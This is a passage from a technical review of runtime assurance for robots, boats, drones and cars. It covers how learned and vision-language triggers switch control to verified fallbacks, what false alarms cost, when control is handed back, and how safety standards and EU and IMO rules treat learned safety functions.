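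The theorem guarantees only that the robot stays away from everything the embedding model flags. The best model for the walking robot missed 18% of the dangerous scenes, and the planner treats a missed danger as free space. The description of the scene can also be incomplete. In the Cruise crash, the software detected the woman's legs but never classified them, so the description given to an embedding model would probably not have mentioned a person to compare with "Near Human".

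The planner also uses a fixed avoidance distance for each type of danger, so it can't leave more room downwind of a fire. The system can replan when things move, but this was shown only in one simple simulation, in which a skydiver was coming down where the robot had planned to land on the ground, so the robot landed on a building instead.

### Choosing from a vetted list

Christensen and colleagues' system, Semantic Lookout, gives the model much less freedom. The model can only choose one of the numbered paths or hold position. To generate the paths, a neural network marks which pixels in a single camera image show water. The software then draws straight paths ahead of the boat and removes any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of anything else. From the rest, it picks paths that are well spread out and fixes them to positions in the harbor, so that they don't shift if the boat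 drifts while the model computes its answer. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot (0.5 m/s) until an operator takes over or the alert clears.

The vetting is useful but does not prove that a path is safe. It relies on a learned model to recognize water, and a 40-pixel margin covers fewer meters close to the boat, where clearance matters most. It also doesn't check what is in the water, so a path across an area where people are diving can pass every test. The vision-language model has to reject such a path.

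The harbor test measured how well the models did that job, counting a choice as acceptable if at least 60% of the human judges marked it acceptable. The group queried each model three times per scene and used the majority choice. The best model's overall rate was 68%, but its rate varied widely between hazards.

| Acceptable choices, out of 10 scenes each | Best model | Always hold position | Always take the path farthest right |
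|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Diver-down flag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Warning sign | 8 | 7 | 1 |

No single fixed maneuver worked everywhere, though ten scenes per hazard are too few to rank the three columns reliably. The judges accepted going right in most scenes with people in or under the water but in only one with a warning sign. They accepted holding the boat in position, which is also the system's default when the model fails to answer, in only one of the ten scenes with a diver-down flag. For the Cruise car, by contrast, staying put would have been far better than pulling over.

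A model can also describe a hazard correctly and still do no better than a fixed rule. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for understanding the scenes, close to the best score of 0.87. But for all four hazards, its choices scored exactly the same as always holding position, so it probably held position nearly every time. The instructions told the models to hold when uncertain. With instructions that encouraged movement, the best model's acceptance rate fell from 68% to 59%.

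For the ten fire scenes, the group also simulated where the boat would end up. After a minute of following the best model's choices, the boat was on average 3.5 m farther from the fire. Going straight ahead brought it 4.3 m closer, the path farthest right brought it 2.9 m closer, and holding position left the distance unchanged. More than half of the model's total gain came from one scene, in which the boat moved 19.5 m away. In the first ten seconds, the model's choices brought the boat slightly closer to the fire on average. The simulation assumed that the fire did not move.

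The group then ran the system five times on a real 5-meter boat, with a diver-down flag on a buoy. A person raised each alert by hand, so the runs did not test the fast detector. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. In one run, it recognized the flag, recommended slow speed and a wide berth, and chose a path along the middle of the channel. In all five runs, a remote operator took over with a joystick and brought the boat safely to a dock, though three of the five operators had never driven a boat.

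The operators matter in this design because the draft international code for autonomous ships requires immediate human override. The joystick takes effect immediately but gains full control only after a short transition. If an operator gives a command equal and opposite to the autopilot's, the boat keeps following the autopilot, though more weakly, until the two commands cancel a third of the way through the transition. Several operators were unsure whether the autopilot was acting or just making suggestions, and they found the model's explanations too long to read while steering.

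### Free goals or a vetted list?

A model that can choose its own fallback goals can handle more scenes than one that must pick from a list. Suppose a drone has two approved landing sites, one flooded and the other full of people. A model limited to those two sites has no good option, while FORTRESS could find an empty roof nearby. Christensen and colleagues note that in the harbor, too, the safest path was sometimes missing from the list, which contained only straight paths within the camera's view.

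A vetted list limits the damage when the model is wrong. If every entry has passed a verified check from the robot's current state, even a random choice keeps the robot within its state-based guarantee. People can also inspect the sites beforehand for dangers that no camera would reveal. For example, a roof may look flat and empty but be too weak to carry a drone. Molmo could mark it as a landing site, and FORTRESS would let the drone land there unless the list of dangers included something like "Fragile Surface" and the camera picked up some sign of it. Ganai and colleagues report that the vision-language models they used sometimes proposed unsafe goals, such as places near people or cars.

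The two approaches can be combined. A model could propose goals freely during normal operation, and a decision module like that of Black-Box Simplex could add a goal to the list only after verifying a complete plan to reach it. After an alarm, the slow reasoner would choose from that list. The robot would keep its state-based guarantee and have more goals to choose from than its designers had approved in advance. Nobody in these studies has built such a system. The plans would have to remain valid during the slow reasoner's delay, as AESOP's do, and the final choice would still depend on how a learned model interprets the scene.

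After a collision, a fixed rule may be safer than any of these systems. The rule could be that a car that has hit something it can't identify stays where it is until a person has looked at the camera images. In the Cruise crash, remote operators connected within five seconds, so the wait could have been short. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have pushed the designers toward moving the car out of the way.

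## What do needless switches cost, and when may control be handed back?

A needless switch can leave a robotaxi blocking a street. Even a detector that is rarely wrong can cause many needless switches, because it checks the scene at every control step. At ten checks a second, the 5% false alarm rate that Sinha and colleagues chose for AESOP's main tests would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. If each answer from the slow reasoner took 3.1 seconds, as in their test queries, a drone with this error rate would spend about 60% of its time waiting for answers.

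| False alarms per check | Average time between false alarms, at 10 checks a second |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 17 minutes |
| 1 in 288,000 | 8 hours |

When frames are correlated, false alarms cluster. Suppose that 5% of normal frames still cause alarms, but in episodes that last five seconds each. The robot spends the same share of its time in alarm, but a new episode begins only every 100 seconds, so it switches less often and stays in its fallback longer each time.

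Firing only after three flagged frames in a row, a common remedy, also fails when errors are correlated. If errors were independent, this rule would reduce false alarms from one every two seconds to about one every 14 minutes, and would delay correct alarms by only 0.2 seconds. If errors come in five-second episodes, it would remove almost none of the false alarms. An operator therefore needs the number of false alarms per hour or per mission, which can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone. Detectors calibrated on whole successful runs come closer to providing this, because their 5% is a share of runs rather than of frames.

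### Lost work, worn parts and bad places to stop

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of needless braking in the CARLA simulator. They added a monitor to a fine-tuned version of LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model. The monitor braked hard whenever it estimated that a collision was less than two seconds away. False alarms made the car stop and restart repeatedly, until the simulator ended many runs because the car was blocked. The average share of the route completed fell from 45% to 34%, and the infraction score, which is 1 for a run without violations, fell from 0.75 to 0.66.

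Rapid switching back and forth can make a robot's motion jerky and wear out its actuators. Jäger and colleagues describe this problem in safety filters, which adjust unsafe commands. Near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can turn a filter on and off many times a second. A Simplex architecture can also switch rapidly if the baseline controller brings the robot just inside the boundary and the advanced controller immediately pushes it out again.

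Some fallbacks cause harm when the switch was unnecessary. Phan and colleagues tested a simulated artificial pancreas whose baseline controller turns off the insulin pump. This protects the patient from low blood sugar, but blood sugar rises if the pump stays off needlessly. Similarly, a car whose fallback is to stop in its lane may be hit from behind on a highway.

These risks add up because real hazards are rare. If missions last 20 minutes, one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, and one mission in 1,000 has a hazard, the detector raises about 1,200 false alarms for every real hazard. With the invented error rates used earlier, the trigger prevents harm in at least 83% of hazards. If every alarm started a fallback, the trigger could cause more harm than it prevented once more than one needless fallback in about 1,450 caused equally serious harm. A slow reasoner that dismissed 90% of the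 false alarms would raise the tolerable rate of harm per needless fallback to about one in 145. That is a strong reason to include one, even though it also dismisses some correct alarms.

### Why handing control back is harder

The decision module can switch to the baseline controller without identifying what went wrong. To hand control back, it needs evidence that the problem is over. The problem may lie in the advanced controller, and a neural network that hasn't changed will usually repeat its mistake when the robot returns to the same situation.

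In the original Simplex architecture, according to Phan and colleagues, an advanced controller that had issued an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. That is reasonable for a factory testing new software, but a delivery robot would need someone to re-enable its controller after every false alarm.

One simple rule is to wait for a minimum time, called the *dwell time*. Jäger and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. A stable controller may let a deviation grow briefly before it shrinks, and frequent switches can repeat the growth without leaving time for the recovery. Suppose that after t steps under either controller, the deviation is at most κρᵗ times its initial size, where κ is at least 1 and ρ is below 1. The deviation is sure to have shrunk by the next switch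 if each controller runs for at least τ steps, with

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) uses this condition to prove that the state stays bounded. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, for example, 11 steps between switches are enough. If the system switched every 5 steps, the deviation could grow by up to 77% in each interval.

A Simplex architecture can't apply this rule in both directions, because a minimum time for the advanced controller could delay a switch that safety requires. Jäger and colleagues therefore apply it only to the return to the advanced controller, which happens if the predicted next state is in the recoverable region and a time T_d has passed since the baseline controller took over. The formula for τ also assumes that both controllers are stable. Nobody has proved this for a typical advanced controller, so the verified test is still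 needed after the wait.

A fixed wait is often longer than necessary. In their 2026 system, Jäger and colleagues instead hand control back once the robot is well inside a small ellipsoid around its path, meaning xᵀPx ≤ αc, where c marks the ellipsoid's edge and α is less than 1. The gap between this threshold and the edge, known as *hysteresis*, prevents a small disturbance from immediately causing another switch.

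### How Neural Simplex returns control

Phan and colleagues propose two return conditions for their Neural Simplex Architecture, both stricter than the test for taking control away. The first simulates the neural network for the next T steps and returns control only if no switch would occur in that time. They used T = 10 for the artificial pancreas and for a pendulum on a cart. The second requires the robot to be far enough from the switching boundary. For a small rover among obstacles, the shortest distance reading has to satisfy

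l_min ≥ m·v_max·dt + d_safe + d_brake + ε.

Here v_max is the top speed, dt the control period, d_safe the required clearance, d_brake the braking distance from top speed, and ε an allowance for gaps between the sensors. The margin is the distance traveled in m control periods. With the group's values, the main controller gets control back when the rover is 0.81 m from the nearest obstacle. At top speed, it loses control if the rover's next position would be less than 0.41 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five periods at top speed.

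The rover's baseline controller also has to create that distance. It brakes to a stop, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives away until the return condition holds. A baseline controller that only brakes could leave the rover in front of an obstacle forever.

The architecture also retrains the network so that it is less likely to repeat its mistake. While the baseline controller drives, the network continues to propose commands, which the rover doesn't carry out. A simulation computes where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalizes those that would have required a switch. The rover switched to its baseline controller in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates to the network. The group then tested different versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting positions, with switching disabled.

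| Version of the network | Runs that would have needed a switch | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 907 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 |
| Initial training extended by 3 million steps | 78 | 879 |

Retraining worked much better than extending the initial training, probably because it concentrated on situations near the switching boundary. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller with other obstacle layouts. The network still needed the switch in 8 runs.

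Whether a network issues unrecoverable commands also depends on how it learns from its mistakes. In a separate pendulum test, the group replaced unrecoverable commands with safe ones and trained networks only on the replacements. These networks issued at least one unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 test runs. Networks that were penalized for their own unrecoverable commands issued none.

Retraining is riskier with a semantic trigger, because the penalties depend on the accuracy of the alarms. Neural Simplex gets its alarms from a verified test. If a language model supplied them, the robot could learn to avoid a harmless keyboard, or learn nothing from a hazard that the model missed.

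### When the slow reasoner dismisses a correct alarm

When the slow reasoner wrongly judges an anomaly to be harmless, it cancels a correct alarm, and AESOP's planner cannot check that judgment. In the air-taxi test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 made this error on 11% of the dangerous anomalies.

Querying the model repeatedly can make it more likely that the robot resumes when it is unsafe. Suppose a robot stops in front of a hazard, queries the model every few seconds and drives on after the first all-clear. If each answer has an independent 11% chance of being a false all-clear, the chance of getting at least one within ten answers is 69%. Requiring three all-clears in a row would reduce the chance for any given three answers to about 0.1% if the errors were independent. The robot should try to get a different view between queries to make the errors less correlated.

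A strange but harmless object may set off the fast detector again at the next check, because it stays in view after the all-clear. The designers could prevent these repeated alarms by adding the object to the detector's store of normal experiences. But if the all-clear was wrong, the detector would then fail to flag a real hazard.

A verified decision module can set conditions for returning control, even though it can't check whether the model's judgment is right. It can require the next command to pass the state-based test with a margin, a minimum time to elapse, the model's picture to have been taken after the alarm, and at least one fallback to remain reachable. It can also limit the number of returns, for example by keeping the baseline controller in command until a person intervenes if two all-clears are each followed by a new alarm. None of these checks would detect a burning roof,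 so the module needs evidence from another source for that.

### Combining learned and verified perception

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses one common danger, an obstacle that a car's neural network fails to detect. It adds a geometric algorithm that independently looks for obstacles in data from a laser scanner (LiDAR). The paper proves how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the network has missed and the car might hit, the car brakes to a stop.

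The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and requires a speed limit. In the group's simulation, the algorithm was guaranteed to detect the back of a sedan from about 21 m, so the car could drive at up to 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). On real driving data from Waymo, an automatic comparison suggested that the algorithm had missed 163 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. After inspecting these cases by hand, the group concluded that all came from inaccurate labels or the algorithm splitting one vehicle in two.

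The proof limits missed obstacles but not needless braking, because it doesn't cover the parts of the algorithm that reduce false positives. The car also suspends its trip until the fault in the network is resolved. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information to avoid some of these stops.

In one approach, the verified layer sends the missed obstacle's position to the learned planner, which can then propose another action. The car carries out the new action only if it passes the verified check, and otherwise brakes. The proof uses the same two cases as classic Simplex and assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe action. If the planner is slow, the car must still start braking in time.

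The verified layer, in turn, uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle the detector missed in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those farther away. The group proves that a failure of the obstacle detector alone can't make the system fail if the lane estimate is correct. They let the verified layer use a learned output only if neither that output nor the detector depends on the other. An error in an output that feeds into the detector, for example, could disable both the detector and its safeguard.

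This link makes the guarantee depend on a learned component. Let f₁ be the chance that a wrong lane estimate directly causes a failure, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle causes one when there is no safeguard, and f₃ the chance that a wrong lane estimate misleads the verified layer. If both learned outputs are wrong, the chance of failure is as follows.

| Design | Chance of failure if both outputs are wrong | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5, f₃ = 0.4 (invented) |
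|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 36% |
| No verified layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 60% |

Bansal and colleagues argue that this case was already outside the guarantee, because a car with a wrong lane estimate is unsafe anyway. But the older design would still have braked for an obstacle that the new one might place in the wrong lane. The lane estimate can cause the system to skip part of a verified check, contrary to Wan and colleagues' principle. In the group's test system, both outputs came from a single network that used the same camera and LiDAR data. Neither output was computed from the other, but a bad image could corrupt both.

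Lane information helped in a simple simulation with clear weather, no traffic and one parked obstacle that the network had missed. When the obstacle was beside the car's lane, Perception Simplex completed 1 of 10 runs, the version with lane information completed 7, and the unprotected network completed all 10. When the obstacle was in the lane, the unprotected network crashed every time, while both protected versions stopped every time.

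The group tested the link from the verified layer to the planner separately, in another simulator. There, the car got around the obstacle and finished 29 of 39 runs. They compare this with the earlier runs, in which no car passed an obstacle in its lane, but those runs used a different planner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the link contributed. They haven't yet tested both links in one system.

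### A monitor that never switched

Li and colleagues also tested a Simplex-style monitor with handwritten semantic rules. One rule required the car's planned path to bend by at least 20 degrees in the right direction before a turn. The other required the car to start moving within 1.5 seconds when the throttle was applied. If the car broke either rule, the simulator's own rule-based driver took over for at least 20 steps, or about a second, and returned control once the rules held again.

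The study tested the monitor on 16 routes in eight towns, with five repetitions. Its main purpose was to improve LMDrive by rewriting the text input to link hazards to the next maneuver. For example, an instruction to turn left would include the need to yield to a pedestrian first. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions, and a higher score is better.

| Driving system | Score without the monitor | Score with the monitor |
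|---|---|---|
| Original LMDrive | 32.5 | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuned LMDrive | 32.5 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuned LMDrive with rewritten text | 40.5 | 35.7 |

With the monitor, the weaker systems scored slightly higher and the best one scored lower. Li and colleagues checked the logs of 96 runs of the two fine-tuned systems and found that neither rule had fired, so switching did not affect those runs. But the monitor's software also limited steering to 80% and throttle to 90% of their ranges at every step, whether or not a rule was broken. Li and colleagues conclude that these limits cut short the sharper evasive maneuvers that the rewritten text encouraged.

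This is the most plausible explanation, since the switch did nothing, but designing more flexible limits is left to future work. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for 40.5 and 35.7 overlap slightly, so the drop doesn't meet the group's own standard for a clear difference.

Researchers should therefore count the switches before they attribute any change in performance to switching. They should also run the system with the switch disabled and everything else unchanged. To estimate how many switches were needed, they should simulate what would have happened without them, as in the runway experiment with Fallback-Safe MPC. No switches occurred in Li and colleagues' tests, although the cars with the monitor completed less than half of their routes on average. The 20-step minimum takeover was never used, so its usefulness remains unknown.

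## Do safety standards and law allow a learned component to decide the switch?

Most of the relevant documents leave room for a learned trigger that works alongside a verified safety function. Using a learned trigger to replace the verified function is much harder to justify. The documents cover safety functions or AI in general, not language models that trigger a switch, so the conclusions here about both uses are interpretations, not official rulings.

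### Aircraft

The document closest to the Simplex design is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organization ASTM. A drone maker can use it to support an application to an aviation authority.

F3269 calls the advanced controller the complex function. It can be a neural network, a purchased part without documentation, or even a person, such as the pilot in the standard's example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. The other components are an input manager that checks data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. All must be *assured*, meaning that enough evidence shows an acceptable level of rigor. The required level depends on how much harm a failure of the complex function could cause.

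The designers must also determine the system's coverage,

(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …).

Each F is the set of operating points where design-time evidence shows that one recovery function works, and each D is the set where such evidence shows that one monitor detects misbehavior. The aircraft may use the system only within the coverage these sets define. Nobody can yet show at design time in which scenes a language model will recognize a burning roof, so if the model were the only monitor, there would be no D and the coverage would be empty. In practice, F3269 therefore rules out replacing the verified monitor with a language model.

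An added trigger could go in the safety monitor or in the complex function. The safety monitor may combine several monitors that use different methods, with an arbitrator to resolve conflicts, but each of them has to be assured. Putting the trigger in the complex function is easier. The verified monitor can then overrule the trigger and any maneuver it selects, like any other unassured output. But the drone maker can't claim credit for a trigger placed there, so the aircraft has to be assessed as if it had no protection against burning roofs.

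The model's answer could also reach the monitor through the input manager, which converts unassured data into assured data. It checks that values are in range and compares measurements with known models of behavior. These checks can confirm that the answer is a valid 0 or 1, but they can't confirm that the roof is on fire unless another sensor provides evidence.

F3269 also requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to ensure that a recovery function has its output ready when the monitor selects it. If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk. A language model that made this choice would be performing the function of an assured component. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing frequent switching.

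### NASA's machine-checked proof

At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the Simplex argument in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition under which the advanced controller may stay in command, and G a condition from which the baseline controller can keep the drone safe. The monitor checks M at least every τ seconds. The system is safe if engineers can prove three things:

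1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. If the advanced controller runs from a safe state under this monitoring, S continues to hold, and so does M or G.
3. If the baseline controller starts when G holds, it keeps S true for as long as it runs.

The advanced controller can remain a black box, apart from simple limits such as a top speed, but M can't. If M is just "the language model reports no danger," nobody can prove the second statement, because the model might report danger too late. If M also requires a verified test to pass, the proof still works as long as G holds whenever that test passes. A needless alarm then always hands control to a baseline controller that can keep the robot safe.

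One of the group's examples is a drone that must keep a minimum distance from the drone ahead. While working on the proof, they found that it required an upper limit on τ. However, the paper's formula for the switching distance seems to contain an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rear drone closes in at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and has a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds. It needs 11 m beyond the minimum distance, 1 m for the delay and 10 m for braking, but the printed formula gives slightly less than 10 m. An engineer should therefore derive the distance again or check it against the published proof files.

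### Industrial robots

ISO 13849-1 is the main international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, such as stopping a robot when someone opens a gate. The designer uses a risk assessment to assign each function a required *performance level* from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the rate of dangerous failures.

| Performance level | Average dangerous failures per hour |
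|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

ISO 10218 sets the rules for industrial robots and their installations. Its 2011 edition generally required level d and a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition gives more explicit requirements for individual safety functions, and level d is still typical for stopping a robot to protect people.

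To reach a performance level under ISO 13849-1, a safety function needs a low failure rate and must also meet requirements for circuit structure, fault detection, and how engineers specify, write and test the software. Engineers can write a testable specification for "stop when the gate opens," but not yet for "stop when the scene looks dangerous." This makes it very hard for a language model to replace a safety function under these standards.

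Adding a learned trigger is much easier. Ordinary control software can already stop a robot without a performance level, so a learned trigger could too. The risk assessment must not rely on the trigger, and the trigger must not be able to block or delay the verified stop.

### Why a miss rate is not a failure rate

Suppose, with invented rates, that a robot meets one semantic hazard per 1,000 hours and its trigger misses 5% of them. The rate of unhandled hazards is

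1/1,000 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one every 20,000 hours. This number lies in the range for level a and is 50 times the upper limit for level d. But it does not show that the trigger has reached level a, because the two rates count different events.

The rate in ISO 13849-1 describes how often equipment fails in a way that disables the safety function, for example when a relay sticks. Engineers calculate it from component data and from how well the system detects its own faults. The 5 × 10⁻⁵ figure covers cases in which all the equipment works but the model misjudges the scene. A model running on a computer with only 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, well within level d, would still miss 5% of the hazards.

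The rate of unhandled hazards also depends on where the robot works. If hazards were ten times rarer, the rate would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the computer would break down just as often. ISO 13849-1 addresses design errors through its rules for development and testing, not through the failure rate. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

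A regulator could still set a limit on unhandled hazards. If a robot meets one hazard per 1,000 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁶ unhandled hazards per hour would allow the trigger to miss 1 hazard in 1,000. Conformal calibration needs about 1,000 recorded hazards to bound the miss rate at that level, which would take a single robot about 114 years of continuous operation.

### Guidance on AI in safety functions

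ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements. It classifies AI systems by their role and by how well engineers can establish their safety properties. AI that makes decisions within a safety function needs the strongest evidence. The report treats AI outside the safety function separately. This includes AI that further reduces risk but could fail without making the remaining risk unacceptable.

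An added trigger fits that description if the robot is acceptably safe without it, but a trigger that replaces the verified test makes decisions within the safety function. The report allows this when engineers can establish the necessary properties using existing standards or additional methods they identify. No such methods exist yet for a large language model judging open-ended scenes. ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

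### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers warehouse robots, for example, but generally not aircraft, cars or ships.

The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A semantic trigger meets this definition if the manufacturer installs it to protect people, whether it replaces a verified function or is added to one. Adding the trigger to a verified test preserves the state-based proof but does not exempt the trigger from the Regulation.

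One of the Regulation's higher-risk categories covers safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour." Another covers machines with such systems built in. An independent body must assess whether products in these categories meet the requirements, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The law therefore gives learned safety functions a route to market and bans neither design outright.

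The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a model that stops learning before it is sold. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, argues that a system trained in advance can still count if it was designed to adapt its behavior based on that learning, but this is not an official interpretation. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission has released draft chapters of its guide to the Regulation and may still change them. Until the Commission settles the question, a manufacturer would be wise to plan for an independent assessment.

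The technical requirements make it harder to replace a verified function. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a trigger that misses 5% of hazards would violate this requirement if it were the only protection. However, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective in the Regulation, the machine must come as close as possible. This exception could help justify a trigger for fires that no other device on the robot can detect, but it would hardly justify replacing a laser scanner that already works.

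Other requirements affect how the trigger works:

- A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard, so a robot that queries a model in a data center needs a safe rule for missing answers.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.
- A machine must not change the settings or rules of its safety functions if this could be hazardous, even while it is learning. This could prevent a robot from automatically adding objects to its fast detector's store of normal experiences after the slow reasoner dismisses an alarm.
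- Machines with self-evolving behavior must stay within their defined task and space. They must also be able to record data about safety decisions made by software, and the data must remain available for a year.

In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the law so that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organization. Manufacturers may therefore have to meet the general requirements for up to a year and a half without knowing the final AI-specific ones. In the meantime, they can use standards recognized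 under the AI Act to show that they comply.

### Autonomous ships

Christensen and colleagues designed their boat around a 2024 draft of an international code for autonomous ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the final version, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), in May 2026. It took effect on July 1 but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), but IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships where practicable.

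Under the code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its design conditions. If the ship as a whole leaves its operational limits, it should enter a predefined *fallback state*. The procedures for entering and leaving this state should be predefined and testable. The ship's response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. If a single system leaves its design conditions, the ship can continue as long as it stays within its operational limits.

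A semantic trigger added to other safeguards fits these rules well, because the code is technology-neutral and recommends independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk. The trigger could also help a ship detect that it has left its design conditions, such as when divers are nearby. The general rules do not rule out a learned trigger as the only safeguard. But the code defines autonomous equipment as "designed and verified" to determine its actions under specified conditions, and under the code the ship should be as safe as a conventional one. A model with a substantial miss rate would have difficulty meeting that standard alone.

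The requirement for a predefined response also limits how freely a model can choose a fallback. Semantic Lookout's model picks from paths that other software has vetted, and engineers can specify and test the vetting procedure in advance. A response would be harder to defend as predefined if the model could propose any destination.

The code also aims to ensure human oversight, and the ship's master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board. The 2024 draft required that it be possible to override automatic navigation at any time, where *override* means taking control of a function that is under autonomous or remote operation.

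People need time to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments with automated inland vessels that suggest operators can need more than 20 seconds to do so, even in simple situations. In another study they cite, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. A ship moving at 5 m/s (about 10 knots) travels 100 m in 20 seconds, so its fallback has to keep it safe for at least that long without human help. If the trigger misses the hazard, the operator may not receive an alert at all.
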